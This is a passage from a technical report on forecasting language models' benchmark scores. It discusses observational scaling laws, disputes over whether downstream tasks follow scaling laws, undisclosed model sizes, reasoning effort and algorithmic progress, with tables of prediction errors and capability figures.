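Part of the scatter exists because a single line treats all developers alike. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, allows for their differences. It assumes that all models share a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. Its three equations are:

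log[E / (1 − E)] ≈ β · S + α

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

B_i ≈ γ_i · S

E is a model's error rate on the task to be forecast, C is its pretraining compute, and B_i is its error rate on benchmark i. S is a short list of numbers that measure the model's capabilities. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe the efficiency of family f, while α, β and γ_i are the same for every family. Within one family, substituting the second equation into the first gives an ordinary scaling law. Across families, the forecaster can calculate S from benchmark results without knowing C, so the method also works for models of undisclosed size.

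Ruan and colleagues obtained S by applying principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Three components captured about 97% of the variance. Within each family, the first component rose nearly linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. Many families have only a few models, however, so these fits are less impressive than they look. Llama-2's R² of 1.00, for example, comes from three models.

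The slopes differ widely between model families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 to the first component for Llama-2, 0.29 for Falcon and 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta. To put families on one scale, Ruan and colleagues calculate how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to match a given model. By the first component alone, a Falcon model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches a Llama-2 model trained with about 4 × 10²³.

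They then fitted curves to weaker base models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four tasks. The table shows their mean squared errors converted to typical errors.

| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
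| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The comparison favors capabilities partly because they are measured by testing the same models whose scores are being forecast. A forecaster can use them to predict a released model's score on a new task, but can't use them for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted gains from two techniques applied after pretraining. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, it does so several times and gives its most common answer. Neither technique changes the weights, so neither is post-training as defined here. The procedure is to fit one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it. The gap between the curves is the predicted gain, and their published curves for GSM8K give these values:

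| Llama-2-equivalent compute | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2% | 3% | Under 1 point |
| 10²³ | 7% | 19% | 12 points |
| 10²⁴ | 18% | 64% | 46 points |

Assuming that a large model would gain as much as small ones would have led to errors of tens of points. The same procedure could be applied to post-training by fitting one curve to base models and another to the chat models made from them, but Ruan and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work. They did test chat models on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. They predicted GPT-4's results closely from those of weaker models, using capabilities calculated from chat models' benchmark scores. However, they held out only the top 10% of models, so very few predictions were tested.

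### Size, compute or the base model's score

The best predictor depends partly on how early the forecast is needed. The table compares three predictors of the composite score of chat models.

| Predictor | When it is available | R² | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Before training | 0.83 | ± 2.6 points |
| Pretraining compute | Once the amount of training data is settled | 0.92 | About ± 1.8 points |
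| Base model's score | After pretraining | 0.91 | About ± 1.9 points |

The R² for compute comes from Ren and colleagues' earlier set of models, and its band is based on the assumption that scores were as spread out in that set as in this one. The difference between compute and the base score is therefore too small to matter, but both clearly predict a chat model's score better than size does.

The base score helps most when a developer's pretraining was unusually good or bad. Llama-3 8B's base score of 0.43 implies a chat score of about 0.4. The actual score was 1.10, so the forecast was 0.7 points too low, while the forecast from size was 2.5 points too low. The base score can also give a worse forecast than size does. For DeepSeek 7B, the forecast from the base score was 1.6 points too low, compared with 1.0 for the forecast from size.

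Epoch AI relates chat models' scores on individual benchmarks to estimated training compute, using models from many developers. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²⁴ operations. Below that level, most models score close to chance, so a line fitted to small models would miss the rise. On MATH Level 5, scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase but vary much more around the trend.

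### Whether benchmark scores follow scaling laws

All these methods assume that scores change with scale in a regular way, and researchers disagree about how often they do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of base models. They looked for a simple relationship between a model's pretraining loss, x, and its task score, y:

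y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted it closely. On the others, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks with results from a second study, whose base models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in the other, and the two studies used different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range, the same problem that lowers R² for size.

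Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. At Apple, they trained base models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and predicted accuracy, Q, directly from pretraining compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, where Q is the score. Three such increases raise the score to 71%, 84% and then 92%, with each adding less as the score approaches its maximum.

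Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.7 on ARC-Challenge to 5.6 on GSM8K. When they compared methods, a more flexible curve fitted the smaller models better, with an R² of 0.993 against 0.986, but predicted the larger ones worse. A higher R² on existing models therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Methods that first predicted loss and then converted it to accuracy did even worse, which they attribute to errors building up over the two steps.

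The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues tried to predict scores from loss on a wide range of tasks, including many on which small models may learn little. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and left out scores within five points of chance when fitting the formula. When they switched to a dataset of general web text, scores on mathematics and code fell to about chance. A developer who keeps the recipe fixed and checks each task first can evidently predict benchmark scores, but this is weak evidence that one formula works for all developers and tasks.

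Neither study covers chat models. Krajewski and colleagues say that instruction tuning and preference training may require a different formula. They also give average errors, not prediction bands. If the errors were normally distributed, an average error of 2.0 points would mean a 95% prediction band of about five points either way, even with one developer and a modest increase in compute.

### Undisclosed sizes

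As of late 2026, the developers of many leading chat models don't publish parameter counts, so forecasters have to estimate them. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three shifts the predicted composite score by 2.0 points, compared with the original band of 2.6 points. If the 95% range for the size estimate is a factor of three either way, and the error in that estimate is independent of the residual, the band grows to √(2.6² + 2.0²) = 3.3 points, or a factor of about six in size.

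Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. A forecaster who assumes that a strong model must be very large will overestimate how large the next one needs to be.

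Pretraining loss may become an alternative to size for forecasting. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The two companies also measured loss on different text, so a forecaster can't fit one trend line to both sets of figures.

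### Reasoning effort

Models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly after reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

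The reasoning models o1 and o3 score far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A forecast from loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have similar losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to convert such gaps into differences in training compute. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models and used three Llama families to estimate how capability rises with training compute. On their scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3, at its high effort setting, scores 2.51. By their average estimate, that gap corresponds to about 80 times as much training compute. Estimates from the individual families range from 40 to nearly 500 times, but even 40 times is a very large gap for a forecast based on pretraining to miss.

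That gap combines better training with more reasoning at test time. Users can change the amount of reasoning separately, since many reasoning models have a setting for it. Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several chains of thought, can raise scores without changing the weights. On Ruan and colleagues' curves for GSM8K, a model with 10²⁴ Llama-2-equivalent operations gets 58% with one chain and 70% with five. Krajewski and colleagues found that repeated attempts at coding problems raised the chance of at least one success, and that extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute.

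A model tested at two effort settings has one size and two scores, so a line that predicts score from size alone cannot fit both. Differences in effort between models also add scatter around the line. The forecaster should choose a setting in advance and name it in the forecast, or add the logarithm of the tokens generated per question as a second predictor. Settings with the same name may not be comparable, because one developer's "high" could allow far more reasoning than another's.

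### Algorithmic progress

Better methods and data allow newer models to score higher at the same size, so a line fitted to old models increasingly underestimates the scores of new ones. Three Qwen chat models in Epoch AI's data, each with about 72 billion parameters and all released within an eight-month period in 2024, show how quickly this can happen.

| Chat model | Release | Pretraining compute (operations) | MATH Level 5 |
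|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 72B | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |

A forecast based on size would have been the same for all three. Compute increased sixfold. At 17 points per tenfold increase, that accounts for about 13 of the 39 points gained. The rest presumably came from better data and training, including training aimed at mathematics.

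Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because the estimated effect of compute differs among the three Llama families.

We can use this to estimate roughly how long the 26-model line stays useful. If developers increase training data in proportion to size, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a sixfold annual reduction in compute means an annual reduction of about 2.4 times in size. At that rate, an average new chat model would reach the top of the old 95% band after about 1.6 years. With a fiftyfold annual reduction in compute, it would take about nine months. The models in the sample date from 2023 and 2024, so by late 2026 the line is probably far too low for new models.

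Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a lower estimate of progress for pretraining alone. They trained small models using the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 over six years, or slightly less than two per year. Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations and included no post-training, so they don't rule out faster progress among large chat models. But the results suggest that data quality, which developers seldom describe in detail, is a large part of what a forecast from size and token count leaves out.

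Adding release date to the regression would easily account for a steady rate of progress, but the rate changes. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models then became widespread. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses and infers that almost all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. A trend fitted to those years would not have predicted the later improvement in pretraining.

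A forecaster can test any forecasting method on past releases by fitting the line to chat models released before a certain date, predicting the scores of those released in the following year, and counting how many fall inside the band. If most of the scores outside the band are above it, the line needs a correction for date. If they fall on both sides, the band is too narrow.
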